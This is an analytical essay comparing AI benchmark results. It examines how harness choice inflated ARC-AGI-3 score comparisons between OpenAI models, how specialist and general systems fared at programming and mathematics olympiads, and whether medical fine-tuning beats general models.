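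ARC Prize's documents contradict each other about how hard the public games are. The benchmark paper describes them as materially easier than the hidden games, while the testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private set. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but one model's results cannot settle the question.

### Astra's results at each level of reasoning

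ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six settings for how much private reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
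| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Each headline score is the best of six, and the two come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points, which is far too large to be due to chance on 55 games. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than in the Standard harness with the maximum amount.

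Astra also cost less to run with the adapter at every setting. In the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses, across the public and semi-private sets, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six settings, those are about a third of the 480 possible combinations. Since Astra solved nearly everything on the semi-private set with the adapter, the Standard harness probably lowered its score mainly by stopping it from finishing games, and less by making it play inefficiently.

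In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation and ran each setting only once. If the explanation is right, a model's score in the Standard harness depends partly on whether it does its thinking in text that the harness keeps.

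With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed three ARC-AGI-3 scores in one row: 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings to match real use better. The other two scores came from the Standard harness, but the footnote left this out.

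*OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), from the news site The Next Web, repeated the comparison between Astra and Sol without the footnote's caveat. Two days later, The Next Web acknowledged the mistake and gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Other reporters distinguished Astra's two scores from the start. On launch day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with the Standard score and explained that the near-perfect one depended on OpenAI's adapter.

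A comparison with the adapter on both sides would need a semi-private score for Sol, which ARC Prize's article on Astra does not give. On launch day the Hacker News user intenex quoted a sentence from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would get roughly 30% with the same harness. The sentence is missing from a later version of the announcement, so the estimate is second-hand, but it allows a rough comparison:

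| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The published comparison sets Sol's score in the Standard harness against Astra's score with the adapter, a gap of 92 points. Changing only the model gives a gap of 55 points in the Standard harness or about 70 with the adapter. Changing only the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Astra was a very large advance over Sol in either harness, and the mixed comparison made it look larger. The effect on a trend line could be more serious, because a reader would see one enormous jump between two models released months apart.

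### A common interface or each provider's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same information and no help managing it. The benchmark paper argued that a future general intelligence should not need outside help designed for the task. ARC Prize still believes such a system should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and it values having one interface for comparing companies' models.

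But the same interface can affect models very differently. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available, so deleting it after every move removes something they have learned to use. A model trained to write its working into its replies would lose much less. The Standard harness measures how well a model copes with losing its private reasoning, an ability that may matter in unfamiliar software, but it is a poor basis for concluding that one model is worse than another at learning games.

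It is also unclear how similar the models' interfaces were. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% were not fully comparable, even though both were official scores.

The Provider Adapter avoids penalising a model for how its developer trained it, and gives a better idea of what a customer can get. But it also has problems as a way to rank models, because the score includes the company's memory software, which outsiders cannot fully inspect. A company with a good model but weak memory features would look worse than its model deserves. Running Astra with the adapter and Claude without Anthropic's equivalent features would be an unfair comparison, for the same reason OpenAI objected to the original test.

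Matching real use is also hard because products change. OpenAI's launch announcement describes a new memory system in Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier conversation, so it no longer has to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary (compaction). OpenAI planned to make this system the default for Astra within weeks. The adapter that produced the 99.9% score used compaction, so it would soon differ from how Astra runs in one of OpenAI's main products.

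The adapter seems the fairer of the two for comparisons with people, because human testers could remember their thoughts and plans from one move to the next. Preserving the model's reasoning is closer to human memory than discarding every thought it doesn't write down, even though the preserved record may be more exact than a person's memory. The testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so ARC Prize treats a separate experiment, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs, as a test of the model and its tools together.

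François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument in July. In a statement added to The Decoder's article, he said that general settings are acceptable if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all users of its interface. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with labels. This is a sensible solution for anyone who reads the labels, but a fair ranking across companies would still require a score for every model from the same harness.

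### Harnesses built by people who know the games

Chollet rejected harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Such harnesses can reach almost any score on the public games. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 of them by replaying human moves.

The benchmark paper calls the problem task-specific overfitting. It covers any system that someone built with knowledge of the public games and then tested on those same games, whether that knowledge went into the model's training or into the harness. For this reason, ARC Prize shows public scores only on its self-reported community board, for example:

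| Entry | Score on public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| Human Intelligence Harness | 95.3% | not given |
| OpenClaw, a general agent adapted to the games | 5.2% | $2,912 |

ARC Prize built the fourth entry to see how far human knowledge in a harness could take a model. The top three look more general. For example, baseline1 has a model write a Python program that simulates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This method isn't specific to one game and may work well on hidden ones. But developers can watch their systems fail on the public games, adjust them and try again, so a public score doesn't measure how much of the success would carry over to hidden games. The listed costs also leave out any earlier attempts.

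One agent can easily pass on knowledge of the games to another. The software company Agno reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals as it went. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% by learning from those manuals. That is an interesting result about agents teaching each other, but the benchmark is supposed to test how systems handle unfamiliar games, and Gemini had already learned about these from the manuals.

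To measure how well harnesses transfer between games, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The results varied widely. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success on games a harness's designers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

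The example does not support that conclusion very well. According to the paper, the researchers worked from three games, and TR87 was not one of them. If they had not seen it, the 97.1% is evidence that a harness can sometimes help a great deal on a new game. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and choose sensible actions, so the text format did not cause its score of zero without the harness.

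General-purpose harnesses make Chollet's distinction even harder to apply. Strands Agents, which offers software for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in the same minimal harness that its customers use for ordinary work. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness. Some of that difference must come from the test set, because outside researchers cannot get the hidden games, as *Schema* (2026) notes in explaining its own use of the public ones. The harness would probably pass Chollet's test if Strands Agents left it unchanged, but only a run on hidden games could show how much the harness helps.

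Contest entries do run on hidden games, and their developers' experience suggests caution about public scores. In ARC Prize's report on the first 2026 milestone prize, the third-placed entrant says that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that its hand-built tools made its model play worse. Its entry lets a small open model write and run its own Python code. Much like the Standard harness, it drops the oldest messages when the record gets too long, but the model can still keep information in the running Python session.

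Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence than the near-perfect public scores, because ARC Prize obtained it on games that OpenAI's staff should not have seen. OpenAI chose the two settings after studying failures on ARC-AGI-3, but both already existed for other purposes and contain no advice about playing the games. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which the benchmark paper also counts as overfitting. Such training would raise the model's score in either harness, so it cannot be detected by comparing the two scores.

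## Purpose-built and general systems at programming and mathematics olympiads

The organisers of international olympiads write new questions every year, so a system tested during the contest cannot have trained on the answers. Most of the ARC-AGI comparisons lack this safeguard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tried purpose-built systems on olympiad problems in 2024, and general reasoning models overtook them within about a year.

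The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest in which school students get six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks of varying difficulty, and a program earns a subtask's points by passing its hidden tests. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

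### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist system for the 2024 contest. OpenAI started from o1, its first general reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. This extra training concentrated on hard programming problems and taught the model the contest's submission format. Software written for the IOI did the rest:

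1. It split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one. (Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 10,000 per problem.)
2. The model also wrote programs that produced random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. The software kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
3. The software ran the candidate programs on 256 such inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster.
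4. It ranked the clusters using a learned estimate of each program's quality and the program's errors on public and generated tests. A cluster lost points each time the software submitted something from it.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

Clustering avoids wasting submissions on programs that behave alike. OpenAI set the ranking weights by replaying the process on earlier years' olympiads, so the strategy was fitted specifically to this contest.

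During the contest o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The paper compares that with other ways of submitting, and with a later model, o3:

| System | Submissions per problem | How the software chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-written strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
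| o3 | 50 | most computation spent, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360, so o1-ioi passed it only with 200 times the permitted submissions. With that many, the official grader in effect picks out the correct programs, much as in pass@k. The model could evidently write gold-standard programs but could not reliably identify them, and the hand-written selection strategy recovered only 57 of the 206 points between choosing at random and making 10,000 submissions per problem. The score of 362 is useful for judging what the model's samples contained, but a contestant could not get it under the contest rules. At the 2026 contest's limit of one submission a minute, 10,000 submissions for one problem would take almost a week.

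### o3 without the hand-written strategy

OpenAI ran o3 on the same six problems after the contest. It gave o3 each whole problem in one prompt, without dividing it into subtasks, and submitted the 50 programs on which the model had spent the most computation. To check its work on hard problems, o3 often wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. OpenAI concluded that the strategies o3 had learned more than adequately replaced the engineered pipeline.

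The comparison holds the problems, the scoring and the 50-submission limit constant. o3 also sampled far fewer programs, so its lead can't come from having more to choose from. But o3 was a stronger model, trained with more reinforcement learning and on more recent data. The paper doesn't report total test-time computation, and a thousand long attempts could use more than ten thousand short ones. OpenAI states that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search found none of the problems in it.

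Two obvious runs are missing, plain o1 on the olympiad problems and o3 with the hand-written strategy. Simulated contests from the website Codeforces partly fill the gap, because OpenAI rated each stage of o1-ioi separately:

| System | Codeforces rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 134 |
| with a filter that rejects programs failing public tests | 2092 | 285 |
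| with the full strategy | 2214 | 122 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 510 |

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. On the usual Elo formula, a competitor rated d points higher finishes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so the extra training alone would put o1-ioi ahead of o1 in about 68% of contests, and the complete system in about 96%. Three quarters of the specialist's 541-point gain came from choosing among answers, and the simplest filter supplied more than half of it. If a leaderboard had listed the complete system beside plain o1, most of the gap would have reflected selection.

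The o3 rating includes selection too. For each Codeforces problem, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples and let a learned scoring function pick up to ten to submit. On one problem, only six of the samples were right, so ten random picks would have had a 5% chance of including a correct one, yet o3's first submission succeeded. A system that works "without a hand-written strategy" can therefore still generate many answers and select among them. The results show that a better model with simple selection beat an older one with elaborate selection, but not that elaborate selection has stopped being useful.

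### AlphaProof's training on each problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024, two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of them for 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the systems solved them.

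AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal mathematical language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so people first translated the problems into Lean. The system combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing program. For several weeks before the contest, AlphaProof practised by proving or disproving millions of statements.

AlphaProof kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problems, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the originals. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning and report using millions of variants for the hardest problems.

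This is close to the per-task training that HRM and TRM rely on, but those networks learn from solved examples that come with the puzzle. AlphaProof had no such examples. It generated its own exercises, and Lean checked its proofs. Nobody gave it a proof or the final answer, so no solution leaked. Because Lean accepts only valid proofs, AlphaProof also avoided o1-ioi's difficulty recognising a correct solution.

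The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others, while students had nine hours for all six. The announcement does not give the number of solutions found within the official time. At least one must have met that limit and at least one must have missed it, so the score under contest conditions would have been between 7 and 21 points. "Silver-medal standard" fairly describes the proofs, which included one for a problem that only five students solved, but not the performance as a whole.

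### General systems reach gold in 2025

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, as Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both companies had switched to general reasoning models, and their announcements in July 2025 described conditions much closer to a student's:

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 |
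|---|---|---|
| Input | problems that people had put into formal language | the official problem statements |
| Time | up to three days for a problem | two sessions of four and a half hours |
| Output | mostly formal proofs | proofs in ordinary language |
| Score | 28 | 35 each |

The limit applies to elapsed time, and a company can run many attempts in parallel within it, so the 2025 systems may still have used an enormous amount of computation. They also had some preparation. Google DeepMind said it had trained its version of Gemini on theorem-proving data and given it worked solutions and general hints about olympiad problems. This preparation was much less specialised than AlphaProof's, but it went beyond a plain prompt.

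In informatics, OpenAI announced in August 2025 that a group of its general reasoning models had reached gold level at that year's IOI with 50 submissions per problem. The companies revealed little about how such systems worked. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) criticised this lack of disclosure in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* and published a method that took the open general model gpt-oss-120b to gold on the 2025 problems. The method generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits programs from them in rotation. This is very nearly o1-ioi's strategy, applied to a model that nobody had tuned for the contest.

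### Perfect scores and a new specialist in 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social-media company, both got full marks, 42 points, at the 2026 IMO, according to AFP's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to answer by a deadline, and Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help. An investor at Menlo Ventures gave the problems to four other AI systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Those four scores are informal, but if they are right, the IMO can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

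Nvidia built specialist systems by tuning models from its Nemotron family separately for the programming and mathematics contests. It reported gold-level results at both in *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026). The mathematics system used three trained versions of the model and several rounds of proof search, according to 郑's *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方* (2026).

For informatics, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes Ultra-CC, a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on 22,000 contest problems. A stronger general model wrote the solutions used for training, including its reasoning. In each round, the search software, GenCorrect, generates 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from one another. It then shows the model the subtask scores and some of the earlier programs before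 the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

Ultra-CC scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, where the gold medal cutoff was 361.12. The best student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. Ficek and colleagues kept to the students' time and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 high-end chips. They say the result should not be read as an equal-resource comparison with people.

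For the live run, the team expanded the final round to 1,000 programs and compressed the model for speed. They later ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times, and it averaged 521.7, ranging from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls inside that range, so there is no good evidence that the adaptations helped. The worst of the five runs would have finished just behind Xu.

Ficek and colleagues also tested tuned and general models on the IOI 2025 problems in one harness, with a single attempt:

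| Model | Type | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Ultra before tuning | general | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | specialist | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | general | 55.3% |
| Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2's solutions | specialist | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | general | 66.0% |

Tuning helped, but neither specialist matched its general teacher model. The compressed version used in the live run scored only 52.8%. Ficek and colleagues removed the IOI 2025 problems from their own training data but could not do the same for the general models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both came out in 2026, so their training data may have included those problems.

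Even so, the search seems to have mattered more than the tuning. On IOI 2025, GenCorrect raised the first version of Ultra-CC from 304 points to 502, while tuning had added about 31. That gain of nearly 200 points on a much newer model also weakens OpenAI's suggestion that engineered strategies had become unnecessary. The natural next test would be to run GenCorrect on GLM-5.2, and I would not be surprised if the general model won.

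### How long the specialists' lead lasted

The time between a specialist's result and a comparable general one depends on what counts as comparable:

| Contest | Specialist result | General result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics, same problems | o1-ioi, 213 points, September 2024 | o3, 395.64 points, February 2025 | at most 5 months |
| Informatics, next live contest | o1-ioi, 213 points, September 2024 | OpenAI's general models, gold level, August 2025 | 11 months |
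| Mathematics, next live contest | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points, July 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 35 points each, July 2025 | 12 months |

The five-month delay is counted up to the publication of OpenAI's paper, which does not give the date of the o3 test. Some earlier version had probably passed 213 points already, since o3 beat that score by a wide margin. If the milestone is gold under the official limit, there is no delay to measure, because o1-ioi never reached that milestone.

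The twelve-month gap in mathematics reflects the IMO's annual schedule as much as progress in AI. A general model that could have scored 28 in January 2025, for example, had no new exam on which to show it. The general systems also did better than the specialists in far less time, so they had presumably caught up earlier. Google DeepMind had tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called its results promising, without giving a score. All three figures are best read as upper limits.

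Two contests would be too few to estimate the typical delay even if both delays were known exactly. If they were independent draws from the same distribution, both would fall on the same side of the median half the time, so the range from five to twelve months would have only a 50% chance of containing the median. The delays are not independent either, because the same advance, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, produced the general systems' results in both contests, and OpenAI was responsible for a good part of each.

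These contests are also subject to a selection effect, because they are well known partly for how quickly general models caught up with specialist systems. Anyone who treats specialist results as early signs of general ability should also count the cases where general models haven't caught up. On the pencil puzzles that Sghaier and colleagues used in 2026, for example, TRM was still 56 points ahead of the best language model given a single prompt. Leaving out such cases makes the usual delay between specialist and general results look shorter than it may be.

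## Medical language models compared with the general models they were built from

Ficek and colleagues measured what tuning added to Nemotron by testing the model before and after it. Researchers in medical AI have made many such comparisons. The best-known comparison in the field, however, was between two different models: a medical model from Google and a general model that Microsoft's researchers had prompted but not retrained.

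### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. This was about 19 points above its predecessor. MedQA's US test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) attributes the gain to a newer base model, medical fine-tuning and better prompting. All three changed at once, so the 19-point gain does not show how much the medical training contributed.

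OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, scored 81.4% with five solved examples in its prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised that to 90.2% without changing the model's weights. Their method, Medprompt, first builds a library of solved questions and then uses it during the test:

1. Software converts each question in MedQA's training split into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists.
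2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The software keeps the question only if the answer matches the key.
3. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar questions in the library and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
4. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time. This reduces the effect of its tendency to favour certain positions in the list.
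5. The software submits the most common answer.

Written-out reasoning added 3.4 points, the solved examples 2.2 and the shuffled vote another 2.2. Choosing similar examples instead of a fixed five probably added about one more, because GPT-4 scored 86.9% with fixed examples, generated reasoning and no vote, and the vote accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.3 points between that score and the full method's 90.2%. These figures are approximate because each gain depends on the order in which Nori and colleagues added the steps.

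The ranking depended on the prompt. GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 by five points with the basic prompt, matched it when the prompt included reasoning GPT-4 had generated as a model to follow, and led by 3.7 points with the full Medprompt method. That lead is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Medprompt also used benchmark data. When answering a new question, it looked up examples in a library of MedQA training questions that had been filtered using the answer key. Google had instead used data from some of the same benchmarks to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2's weights.

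Both systems also combined several answers. Med-PaLM 2 needed up to 44 model calls per question, while Medprompt needed five. But building Medprompt's library takes at least one call for each of about 10,000 training questions, or roughly eight for every test question. Including those calls raises Medprompt's total from about a ninth of Med-PaLM 2's to about a third.

To avoid tuning their prompts to the test, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Across nine medical datasets, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the unseen part and 90.6% on the rest. Medprompt also helped about as much on exams in subjects such as law and accounting as it did in medicine. The GPT-4 result showed that a model could get a top score on MedQA without medical fine-tuning, but comparing it with Med-PaLM 2 could not show whether fine-tuning had helped Med-PaLM 2, because the two systems had different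 base models.

### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares seven medical language models, and two more that also read images, each with the general model it was built from. Meditron-70B, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 70B after further training on clinical guidelines and medical papers. The two models have the same design and size, so any gap between them should come from the extra training.

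The data used to adapt a general model to medicine is not always purely medical. Clinical Camel's training data included general chatbot conversations. It also included 4,000 MedQA questions, so Jeong and colleagues left out the model's MedQA results.

Jeong and colleagues also chose a prompt for each model separately. Details as small as writing an option as "(A)" or "[A]" can change a language model's score, and the format that suits one model rarely suits another, so using a prompt chosen for the medical model would put its base model at a disadvantage. For most models, the researchers tried 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of three solved examples, then ran the test with the one that did best on up to 500 validation questions. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers kept it and searched only for the best examples.

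To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. The medical model won if the middle 95% of those differences was entirely above zero, lost if it was entirely below, and tied otherwise. Under this rule, a medical model exactly as good as its general counterpart would still win about 2.5% of the time and lose equally often.

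These are the medical language models' results on 13 sets of text questions, with three solved examples in the prompt:

| How the model answered | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote its answer freely | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Had to choose an option letter | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the first row, which makes medical training look harmful. However, free answers were marked strictly, and a model got no credit if it repeated the list of options or answered ambiguously. When the software allowed only option letters, the losses fell by more than half, so many of them probably came from badly formatted answers rather than lost medical knowledge. The main finding, that the extra training seldom helped, holds either way because the win rate hardly changed.

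Only BioMistral-7B beat the general model it was built from more often than it lost, both with and without solved examples, and its scores were fairly low in absolute terms. The image-reading models showed no consistent benefit either. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned from the same medical papers in their original training.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on terms that favoured the medical models. They chose the prompt for each medical model alone, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. With no solved examples in the prompt, the medical language models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%, and the medical image models' rate rose from 6.3% to 62.5%.

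Two changes produced that jump, the one-sided prompt and the removal of ties. If the ties in the table's first row split evenly, removing them would raise the win rate there from 12% to 37% with no change of prompt. But removing ties probably cannot explain 70.5%, because even if the medical models had never lost under the fair rules, an even split would have given them only about 55%. The prompt probably mattered as well.

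All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests used only questions with fixed answers. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, is newer. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that it did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general benchmarks. It beat much larger general models on medical images, and its 4-billion-parameter version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. Medical training may still be worthwhile for images, or for a buyer who needs a small model.

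Comparisons between unrelated models are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, these results are not evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in generation, training scale and overall ability.

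### Clinical products against general models in 2026

Hospitals often buy finished products whose makers may not disclose the underlying model, in which case outsiders have no base model to test. Exam questions have also become less useful for comparing the products. In *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, Bruce (September 2026) reported that a model from OpenEvidence, which makes a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, had scored 100% on MedQA.

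Two studies from June 2026 compared that tool with general models on questions clinicians had asked at work, and reached opposite conclusions. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published one in *Nature Medicine*. The other is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, by Feng, Patel and colleagues.

| | NYU Langone team | Feng and colleagues |
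|---|---|---|
| Source of the clinicians' questions | the hospital's own GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149 |
| Their task | score each answer from 1 to 4 | choose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | through its website, by hand | through a programming interface |
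| Ahead | the general models | OpenEvidence |

The NYU Langone team also tested UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical reference tool, and ran all the systems on two public benchmarks. On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades answers to health questions against rubrics based on physicians' opinions. GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

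The journal's *Peer Review File* contains strong objections to the first version of the study. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made the HealthBench benchmark, one of the top-scoring systems, and the model that graded the answers. The team replaced the single grader with a vote among three models, although all three were also among the systems being tested.

It then added the 100 clinicians' questions, which had never been public. The physicians did not know which system had written each answer. They gave Gemini an average of 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate, and all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, which the team interpreted as a weakness in communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions. The systems did not differ significantly in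 harmful content or invented facts.

The same reviewer objected that the team had used programming interfaces for the general models and websites for the clinical tools. A website's hidden instructions and limits can change an answer. The team agreed, but said the clinical tools offered no public programming interface. The team queried the general models in February 2026, but queried the clinical tools partly then and partly in autumn 2025. Any answers it kept from autumn came from older versions of the clinical tools.

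OpenEvidence demanded that the study be retracted. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes its complaint of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said the research team had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticised the study's small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce, and its lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. The team had published its rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

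**The study by Feng and colleagues.** Here physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

| System | Questions from OpenEvidence | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
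| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. The company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. They have released all the questions, answers and ratings.

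The company's role and the response rate are still reasons for caution. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style or been used to it. But physicians without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

The ratings for sources are harder to trust. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, yet the physicians in that analysis saw the answers without citations. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which physicians could judge, but they may also have rated sources higher for whichever answer they preferred overall.

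### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its questions from the kind of system that went on to win. Clinicians may ask different tools different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. If other clinicians do the same, each study tested the winning system on the kinds of questions people already preferred to ask it.

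The source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree on HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT on that benchmark in the NYU Langone study, but came first when Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare answers. The NYU Langone team had AI models mark the HealthBench answers against fixed rubrics, which may reward different qualities from those a physician notices when comparing two answers. The studies also used different product versions and means of access, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

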